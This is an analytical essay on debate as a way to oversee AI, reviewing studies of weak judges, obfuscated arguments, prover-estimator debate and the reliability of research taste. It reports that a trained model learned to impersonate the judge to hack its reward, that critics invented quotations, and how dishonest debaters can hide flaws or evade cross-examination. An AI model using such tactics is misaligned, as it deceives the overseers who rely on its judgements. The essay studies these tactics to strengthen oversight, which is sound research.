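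Training is a harder test than scoring finished answers, because it rewards any trick that sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. When the judge read only the solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The researchers consider the stability more important than the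 extra two points, because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training.

To get this result, the researchers had to limit the critic's visible text to 150 words. In trial runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Even under the limit, it wrote in bold and capitals about catastrophic flaws. The researchers point out that a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. This problem would probably be worse for a tacit judgement, because explaining why a curve looks unhealthy takes far more words than pointing out a wrong sum.

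A side experiment used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. The critic became accurate when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or gave noisy feedback. So a critic that could recognise correct solutions had trouble convincing the judge, even in mathematics, where the decisive step is a calculation that anyone can write down.

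Two smaller results are relevant to the rules for a step the judge cannot check. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Giving the proposer a rebuttal then helped, although rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. When a rebuttal disputes a quotation, the judge can check it against the solution, but it cannot check a disputed reading of a kink this way.

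In most of these experiments, the debaters wrote free-form arguments and did not have to split a claim into parts the way Alice does when counting primes. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format.

### Facts the judge does not know

A judge who lacks specialist knowledge is an intermediate case between one who can't see a text and one who lacks an ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weaker models served as judges. In debate, each strong model had to stick to its first answer. In what the researchers call disagreement resolution, the two models looked for the premise or inference on which they differed and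 could change their answers.

Judges were right 49.2% of the time after debates, about the same as guessing between the two answers. They were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, and 57.0% of the time after reading separate arguments from the two models, which did not respond to each other.

The judges had very little to check, so this result is little evidence that weak judges can check a dispute once somebody has found the crux. The two strong models came to agree in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their joint answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge therefore left the decisive step, a specialist fact or a piece of expert reasoning, to the strong models. One model in each pair was right on about 65% of the disputed questions, so a judge who knew to always follow that model would have done better than with either method. Jiang and colleagues assume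 that the models are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on a wrong answer and the judge accepts it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted judges who already had an opinion, which is closer to the kink case. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of their 507 participants held a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

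Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. This fits with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports that in conversations with language models, truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth.

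Part of the 16-point rise could have come from guessing, though. Participants in the debate group began below 50% accuracy, so anyone who gave up a false belief after reading the debate and then guessed would have raised the average. If everyone had guessed the second time, accuracy would have been about 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing would not have raised its average.

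The decisive step was a fact that participants could not confirm from the debate, which had no certified quotations. They presumably judged which account was more coherent and better fitted what else they knew. This shows that people can sometimes move towards the truth without a checkable step. The proof rules that out for ideal debaters, but these debaters were not ideal. Carro and colleagues had to instruct them to keep to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared one. A model's reluctance to argue for a falsehood gives the judge something to notice, and training the model to win debates would tend to remove that reluctance.

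Carro and colleagues also combined individual verdicts into group decisions. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and voting weighted by each person's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). Weighting by confidence works if confident people are more often right, as they were here. Of all the people who had read a debate on a question before answering it, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with three quarters of the 27.6% who were at least 85% confident.

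A group knows more about aircraft than its average member because people's background knowledge differs and some of it is relevant. A panel judging the kink in the loss curve can't be expected to have this advantage if nobody on it has learned to read loss curves. Their confidence will reflect how plausible "keep" sounds to them, and weighting their judgments by confidence would strengthen the original bias.

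AI judges did less well. When given no belief in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already and had little to learn from a debate. On panels made up of copies of one model, each given a belief in its instructions, a lone judge with the correct answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it (25.8% versus 17.7% on three-judge panels). The reverse was true on panels of different models.

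Earlier results for weak AI judges were more encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also tested disputes over matters of fact, using claims about Covid-19 and the climate. Their AI judges gained more from a single adviser who was right than from a debate, but lost more when the adviser was wrong. Debate protected them from these larger losses, especially the weaker judge.

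### Testing a tacit judgement on its own

None of these experiments isolates a step that experts can judge but not fully justify, and that the judge cannot check. Human debates on physics problems in 2019 and 2020 had judges who lacked the debaters' ability, but physics problems have worked solutions that justify the answers. Studies of research taste measure how well experts predict results, but do not include debates.

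This is partly because of how researchers choose questions. They need to know the right answer to score the judge, so they use questions with an answer key, and somebody was able to justify most of those answers. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This makes the data clean and removes most disputes over interpretation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, suggests that a more powerful AI judge could replace the missing answer key for fuzzy tasks, in which it includes taste and open-ended research. Scores would then measure agreement with the stronger judge, which might share the weaker judge's blind spot.

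Later outcomes would make a better answer key. A laboratory could use unpublished small training trials from its archive for which it already knows whether the gain survived at full size. The experiment would first have to establish that the skill exists and is tacit. Specialists and non-specialists would predict the outcomes of half the trials from the same logs and loss curves. The specialists would also write down their reasons as a checklist for someone else to apply. If the checklist did as well as the specialists, their knowledge was only unstated, and a debater could state it. The experimenters would then search the other half of the archive for the kinds of case in which specialists had beaten both the non-specialists and the checklist.

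Non-specialist judges would then decide those cases in one of four conditions:

1. The judge has only the logs and curves.
2. The judge also reads a debate between two specialists.
3. The judge reads a debate between two people who have no experience of training models.
4. The judge reads a debate between specialists, who can also cite a medium-sized run that settles the point.

A coin toss would assign the sides, so judges could infer nothing from which side a debater argued, and the debaters' pay would depend only on winning. The third condition is needed because reading any argument may lead judges to look harder at the curves. The fourth checks that these judges can follow a debate that ends in a checkable step. If judges were equally accurate with specialist and novice debaters, the debates would not be conveying the specialists' skill to them.

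Overall accuracy would not be enough, because a judge who always chose "keep" would score 60% if "keep" were right 60% of the time. The researchers should measure how often judges choose "drop" when the gain later vanished and how often they do so when it lasted. Suppose the two figures were 45% and 20%. Their ratio would be 2.25, above the 1.5 the debate needs to be of any use, and accuracy would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 66%.

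Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% at a 5% significance level with 80% power takes about 350 independent verdicts in each condition. Several verdicts on the same trial are not independent, so the laboratory would need a large archive, which may be the main practical obstacle. Invented material would be easier to obtain. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment in which a programmer wrote page-length fictional descriptions and varied how much of the debaters' knowledge the judge, a smaller model, had. Facts about a fictional subject are easy to withhold, but a skill has to be learned from many examples, so the equivalent would be to use judges who had seen no training runs, fifty, or several hundred.

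If judges did better with specialists than with novices, the transcripts should show why. The specialists might have put part of what they saw into words, which would be encouraging for debate. Or the specialist defending the wrong answer might have argued half-heartedly. Repeating the experiment with AI debaters trained extensively on both sides would help distinguish these explanations, because a gain that came from weak arguments for the wrong answer should shrink as the debaters got better at defending wrong answers.

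## Breaking an intuition into smaller steps

Bob's argument about the training method stopped after four steps because he could say nothing more about the kink. He may have stopped too early. If he could break the fourth step into smaller and smaller claims, the debate might reach one the judge can check.

### A visitor to 1800

One objection to debate is that AI systems may come to have concepts so far from ours that no debate of reasonable length could convey them. We would then be like a stranger in 1800 who hears a time traveler claim to have played the video game Fortnite and an equally well-informed opponent deny it. The stranger has never heard of screens, computers or the internet, so the truth would sound less likely than almost any lie.

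In principle, a tree of simple claims connects what a stranger in 1800 knows or can test to the conclusion that the traveller played Fortnite, so the stranger does not have to learn what a computer is. The tree might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a debate follows only one path through it. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the path might end at the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly, which the traveller can demonstrate. Because the opponent chose which claims to attack, a successful demonstration is also evidence for the rest of the tree.

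This reply assumes that people could understand any concept an AI system uses if they had unlimited time, say a billion years to study how the system arrived at it. Dogs presumably could not, and debate would not work with dogs as judges. If some concepts are beyond us in the same way, the reply fails for those concepts. A debate can also end too early. If both debaters knew that accepted physics was wrong, the one defending it would sound more sensible at first, and a judge who stopped early would side with that debater. The honest debater would do better to start with cases that accepted physics gets wrong and introduce the replacement gradually.

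If Bob is a neural network, there is certainly a tree of smaller steps that shows how he reached his opinion about the kink, because his output is the result of a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the judge could check any of them. But that tree would prove only that Bob really has the intuition. To show that the intuition is right, he would have to go back to the thousands of runs he learned from and argue that what held for those runs will hold for this one. The judge could look up each old run, but Bob would still be relying on his intuition about the curve to say whether the new run is like them in the way that matters.

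In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano draw a similar distinction after a long series of debates between people. They suppose there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data, and say that debate checks the first. They think it plausible that much of what a model knows is supported by some long argument that people could follow at each step. Even where that is true, the debaters have to find their way through the argument, and the experiments showed how hard this can be.

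### Physics for people who have not studied it

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI set out to discover whether non-experts could get correct answers from experts by making them debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the method. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

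The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They set the accuracy target this high because they were looking for a clear, systematic advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical edge. Their early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or ask a new one to regain control of the conversation.

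Barnes and colleagues wanted debaters to know the answer to a question because they understood the problem, not just because someone had observed what happens. A question about a slinky, the toy made of a long loose spring, did not meet this standard. Videos showed beyond doubt what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions, saying that they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater has only empirical evidence to offer.

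That was sensible for their purposes, but it left out the kind of knowledge Bob has. The slinky is an easier case than the kink, because a debater could play the judge the video. Bob has seen many kinks turn out badly, but nobody has a video of what this one will do at full size.

The team introduced a fixed structure to prevent evasion. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and objected to each other's claims. They then made one disputed objection the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

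A dishonest debater could still do well by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. Each of its claims would be true, but together they would point to the wrong answer, and the honest debater would be left attacking its opponent's analysis instead of presenting a better one. AI judges have the same weakness. Elasky and colleagues found that when a critic or judge went wrong, it had usually either accepted the proposer's breakdown of the problem or treated the proposer's claims and examples as verification.

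Alice could use this tactic to defend "keep". She might say that the error kept falling after the kink, that every value in the log stayed within its normal range, and that all three runs finished. If all of this is true, Bob has no false claim to deny. Barnes and Christiano describe later rules that would let him dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. He could then say that a run can meet all three conditions and still have a harmful kink, but if the judge asked why he thought this was such a run, he could again only point to how the curve looks.

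### Questioning a copy

The fixed structure exposed another problem, ambiguity. In one physics debate, the dishonest debater said that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the total displacement of ice and air increased, and it does not. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could adopt the meaning that made that half true.

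The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know what has happened in the debate since. Here the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. Either answer makes one half of the argument false, and the honest debater attacks that half. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction. AI systems are easy to copy. For human debaters, the team proposed replaying the debate from the ambiguous statement, or questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

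Breaking a claimed intuition into smaller steps might reveal that a debater made it up. Suppose Alice can see that the kink is harmful but tells the judge that she has watched hundreds like it turn out harmless. Bob could rescale the disputed curve, hide it among twenty curves from other runs, and ask copies of Alice which kinks are harmless. If a copy identifies the disguised curve as harmful, that contradicts what Alice told the judge. Bob could also ask whether the kink would still be harmless if it were twice as deep or came earlier in training. A debater who had made up the intuition on the spot would probably give inconsistent answers.

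A well-trained liar could simply call every kink of this type harmless, and all the copies would agree. Alice can follow this policy whether or not the kink is harmful, so the proof about the two worlds still applies, and the judge learns nothing against best play. Bob could only catch her by comparing her answers with what later happened to the other runs. This would test her track record, which could be poor even if her answers were perfectly consistent.

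Cross-examination might even favour the liar. The rules allow a debater to put the same question to about ten copies and show the judge whichever reply is most useful. Imagine that Bob's intuition is real but slightly noisy, so that each copy has a 90% chance of agreeing with him. The chance that at least one of ten contradicts him is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Alice follows a fixed policy, so she never contradicts herself. The organisers could correct for this by showing the judge all ten replies, but the judge would then learn only that Bob's opinion is fairly steady.

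### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In another physics debate, Barnes argued both sides of whether one of two pipes would squirt water further than the other. She believed that, without friction, they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. She could not use that confidence under the rules, because a debate has to narrow to a particular claim.

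Barnes and Christiano then found that dishonest debaters could build such arguments on purpose. As far as the two researchers could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question in the study. Barnes and Christiano explain the method with an example from formal logic.

Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and that has an even chance of being true, for instance that some very distant digit of π is even. The argument has two steps:

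1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together the two steps imply *F*, so one of them must be false. The mistake is in the first step if *A* is false and in the second if *A* is true. The honest debater knows there is a mistake but has only a 50% chance of picking the right step to attack.

The dishonest debater now defends each step in the same way, using two more unsettled statements, *B* and *C*. To support the first step, the debater says that *B* implies *A*, and that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. The second step gets the same treatment with *C*. With ⇒ for "implies", this produces four claims:

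| Claim | False only if |
|---|---|
| *B* ⇒ *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *A* is false and *B* is false |
| *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is true |
| (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Exactly one of the four conditions on the right holds, so exactly one claim is false, and each is equally likely to be false. The debater can keep splitting, and after ten splits there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false. A debate that follows a single path will almost always end at a true claim, so the judge checks it, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater.

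The honest debater can sometimes give the judge a good reason to be suspicious of a whole argument without locating the flaw in it. Suppose the dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime because it has no factors below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number is not prime, but cannot say which of the two claims is false without finding a factor, which may be practically impossible. The honest debater can still explain that factors are notoriously hard to find, so the judge should not expect a debater to locate the flaw. Mistakes in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would actually defeat debate.

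The physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest and dishonest ones were both long and delicate. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of either written out. At the end points, the largest disagreement was over a claim that one debater was almost 100% sure of and the other put at 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

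If a conclusion depends on 30 claims all being true, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 74% chance of holding. If each claim has a 96% chance, that drops to 29%. A judge would therefore need to distinguish 99% from 96% to know whether to accept the conclusion. People can sometimes be that sure of a calculation or a quotation, but hardly of whether an old loss curve resembles a new one.

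In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, one reader suggested that the honest debater open a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated in this way. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert might have little to say in it. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel only that one approach will make things "messy" and that another is "cleaner". Barnes concluded that debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, and mentioned another method, imitative generalisation, as an attempt to handle such knowledge.

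An expert's sense that an argument has been set up badly is a form of research taste. It concerns how to analyse a problem, so it can matter even when the judge can check every end point. The expert may be right and still have to choose at random which step to attack.

As a result, Barnes and Christiano scaled back their hopes for debate. They had wanted it to verify any conclusion with an argument that people could follow step by step, however large. They now thought it could support only arguments small enough for the debaters to search for a flaw, or robust enough to survive unless many steps were wrong. They also observed that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses concepts that the expert often trusts from experience.

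### Probabilities without reasons

If neither debater can find the flaw, it may help to let the honest one express a general doubt. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate with two different roles. The prover defends an answer and breaks it down. The estimator says how likely each part is to be true and gives no reasons. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, a debate goes like this:

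1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives the probability that it is correct.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. They repeat the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds.
5. A human judges the last claim.

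The score in each round is based on the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability that his estimates for its parts imply. Alice gains that amount from Bob if the difference is in the direction she predicted, and loses it to him if it is in the other direction. In the last round, Bob's probability is compared with the human's answer instead, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.

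The four claims in the table show why this helps. Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which. He gives each a 75% chance of being true, and adds that they cannot all be true. Suppose Alice, who doesn't know where the flaw is either, picks one at random and says that 75% is too low. She gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false claim and would usually have lost.

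A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all four claims are true. He would then be completely wrong about the conclusion, but wrong by only 25 percentage points about each claim. Each round counts for more than the one before to deter this. If it counts four times as much, a 25-point error carries the same penalty as a 100-point error in the previous round.

How steeply the stakes must rise depends on how easily small errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, *z*′ a list that may contain errors, and *M* the rule for drawing a conclusion from such a list. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every possible pattern of errors,

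P(*z*ᵢ′ ≠ *z*ᵢ) ≤ ε for each subclaim *i* implies P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ ρε.

If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, where ρ is the sensitivity score that Li and colleagues use. A chain of four steps and a two-thirds majority both score 4. A chain of 25 steps scores 25, but a two-thirds majority still scores 4 however many studies it covers, so it is a much better way to support a large claim.

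This definition is from the corrected version of July 2026. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version uses each subclaim's probability on its own and allows errors to be connected in any way. A stable argument therefore has to withstand errors that occur together, as they might if several studies used the same faulty instrument.

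The corrected theorem has two parts. Completeness means an honest prover can win. If Alice, the prover, can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is ρ-stable and *d* levels deep, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. Soundness means lying does not help the prover. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice and access to what she knows. That access is easiest to arrange if they are copies of the same model.

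Soundness holds even if Alice's argument is unstable. But the protocol rejects a true answer if all the arguments for it are unstable, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated arguments for false answers. The reward also becomes very small as ρ rises. With four levels, an honest Alice can count on a reward of 1/1,024 if ρ is 4, but only about one ten-millionth if ρ is 25, which would be hard to detect in training.

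The later protocol from Li and colleagues, which bans sensitive arguments, covers the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and this holds for each question, not just on average. Bob doesn't have to know where the flaw is here either. He picks subclaims at random, and the debaters repeat the debate until he has very likely picked a false one.

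Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she pointed out that the protocol does not solve the physics examples. It avoids accepting dishonest arguments in them, but it also rejects honest arguments that look the same. She allowed that her own debaters might have used poor tactics, and that they could have made their honest arguments more stable with more independent lines of evidence. But she thought it easy to find knowledge with no compact, stable argument behind it, such as that of a system that has learned to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text.

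There is little evidence yet on whether training would produce the strategies in the theorem. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50% although it had the passage in front of it. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way these models learn, and do not regard it as a refutation of the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments. With models this weak, it is hard to say how much of the failure came from the protocol. The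 result does show that training can fail to produce useful probabilities, and an estimator that answers 50% to everything contributes no intuition.

### What Bob can do with a bad feeling

Prover-estimator debate is a clear improvement for someone who senses that something is wrong but cannot say what. Bob can say that the kink has a 13% chance of being harmless without explaining why. Alice then has to show that 13% is too low. She might produce a large set of archived runs with similar kinks, most of which kept their gain at full size. That argument is stable because many of the records would have to be wrong to overturn it, and a human can look up any one of them. If no such evidence exists and Bob's estimates are good, Alice will struggle to find a subclaim where she can predict whether his estimate is too high or too low.

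The protocol works less well for intuitions in favour of something. If an experienced researcher feels that an odd idea deserves six months of work, the prover has to turn that feeling into subclaims, which the estimator can doubt without explanation. A lab that worries mainly about accepting bad ideas might welcome this, but it would also lose good ideas supported only by somebody's taste, unless the human at the end shared that taste.

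It is unclear whether taste can ever have stable support. Brown-Cohen and Irving, writing before the correction, considered independent pieces of evidence as a source of that support, and asked whether a human judge could tell if the pieces were independent. An expert might make five remarks about a loss curve that all come from one overall impression. If the impression is wrong, so are all five remarks, and counting them as five independent pieces of evidence would make the argument look much safer than it is.

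In the discussion of the post, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggested a way to study this. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge cannot see, and argue about whether it uses a particular other theorem. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic will not settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, and therefore which one a textbook would choose. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setting. But the question has a definite answer, so the setup is a promising test of whether debaters can break a judgment of taste into separate claims.

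If they cannot, the debate about the kink reaches its last round with the original question unanswered, and the human has to say whether the kink is harmless. Bob has said 13% and Alice has said that this is too low. If the human answers "harmless", Alice gains 0.87. If the human answers "harmful", she loses 0.13. Writing *h* for the probability that the human says "harmless", her average gain is

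0.87*h* − 0.13(1 − *h*) = *h* − 0.13.

Bob breaks even only if his estimate equals *h*, so the rules reward him for predicting the human's answer, regardless of what would happen to the full-sized model. The theorem treats the human's answer as correct, so it does not distinguish between that answer and the real outcome. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement from solving obfuscated arguments. If the human cannot read the kink and, after studying the logs, reasonably thinks "keep" is more likely, they will answer "harmless" every time. Bob's best estimate is then 100%, even if he can see that the gain will vanish.

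## How reliable research taste, experimental intuition and aesthetic judgement are

The example assumes that Bob reads the kink correctly. In a real laboratory, people would know only that an experienced researcher dislikes the look of a curve, and experienced researchers dislike many curves that turn out fine. The judge in a debate should defer to such a feeling only if such feelings are right often enough to matter.

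### Where good intuitions come from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which professionals' intuitions failed, while Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying people with excellent intuitions, such as fire commanders. They set out to write about their differences and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up a pattern from memory that supplies the answer. The answer is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

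Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. By taking them through particular cases, researchers uncovered a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults. Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. The experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible.

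Feedback can also mislead. A physician in the early twentieth century often had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. They cannot easily tell which parts they are skilled at, because unskilled intuitions feel the same as skilled ones. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, so weak evidence that repeats the same point can make someone very sure. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell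 who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling certain. Bob's confidence is therefore weak evidence about the kink, even if he is sincere.

Experts are inconsistent, too. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The part of the clinicians' judgement that the formula did not capture was mostly noise. Goldberg's result is a reason for caution about measurements like the one by Spangher and colleagues, in which stated criteria left some of the reviewers' shared judgement unexplained. The unexplained part could be unspoken skill, but it could also be habit or fashion.

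"Research taste" covers tasks that vary widely in how well they meet the two conditions. A researcher who tunes small models sees hundreds of loss curves and learns within hours or days how each run ended, but few researchers see many full-sized runs. A researcher who distrusts a method usually drops it, so nobody finds out whether the distrust was justified. Feedback on whether a research direction was worth five years of work is even slower, and by then so much else has changed that it may be impossible to interpret. On Kahneman and Klein's account, researchers should be better at reading a loss curve than at choosing a research agenda.

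There is good evidence that choosing experiments well is a real skill when feedback is quick. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates this skill from programming ability by letting participants only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. It has eight open-ended AI development tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor, and at least two of 24 human experts attempted each task. Participants are scored on how much computing time they need to match the best expert's result. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since both used the same coding agent, the model's saving came from better choices about what to try. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, so their results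 provide little evidence about taste in research where feedback is slower.

### How far researchers agree about proposals

Choosing between research proposals is one of the slower kinds of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. To build the test, they first had to find out whether the researchers agreed with one another.

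A language model wrote 135 short proposals for empirical projects, three for each of 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field and assigned four to each question. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and everyone could revise their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

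Before the discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. After it, agreement was 68% for judgements the researcher held with strong confidence.

That nine-point rise could easily be chance, because there were about 70 comparisons at each stage. Agreement on strong-confidence judgements was already 59% before discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. In a breakdown by researcher, one person supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences, and three people supplied none. Averaging the scores of discussion partners instead of letting them talk did not raise agreement. The safest conclusion is that these researchers mostly disagreed, except in a small set of cases where somebody still felt sure after hearing a colleague's objections.

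For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgements in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different people because often no single person outside the discussion had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

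The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models' results were within the range expected from guessing. The models disagreed with the researchers partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question, which the researchers had been told not to do. The models and the researchers also seem to have valued different things. When models scored the pairs for importance, tractability and novelty, their own preferences followed their importance scores (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), while the researchers' preferences were only weakly related to importance (0.07 to 0.23) and more closely related to novelty (0.36 to 0.51). However, the importance scores came from the models, and the researchers may have judged importance better.

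Filtering the pairs picked out the cases in which taste was already most reliable. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a debate is more likely to be about a case the filter removed.

### Which disagreements talk can remove

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and Fable 5 summarised them, drew up a list of causes and assigned one main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The shares are therefore approximate. The right-hand column below is not from the study.

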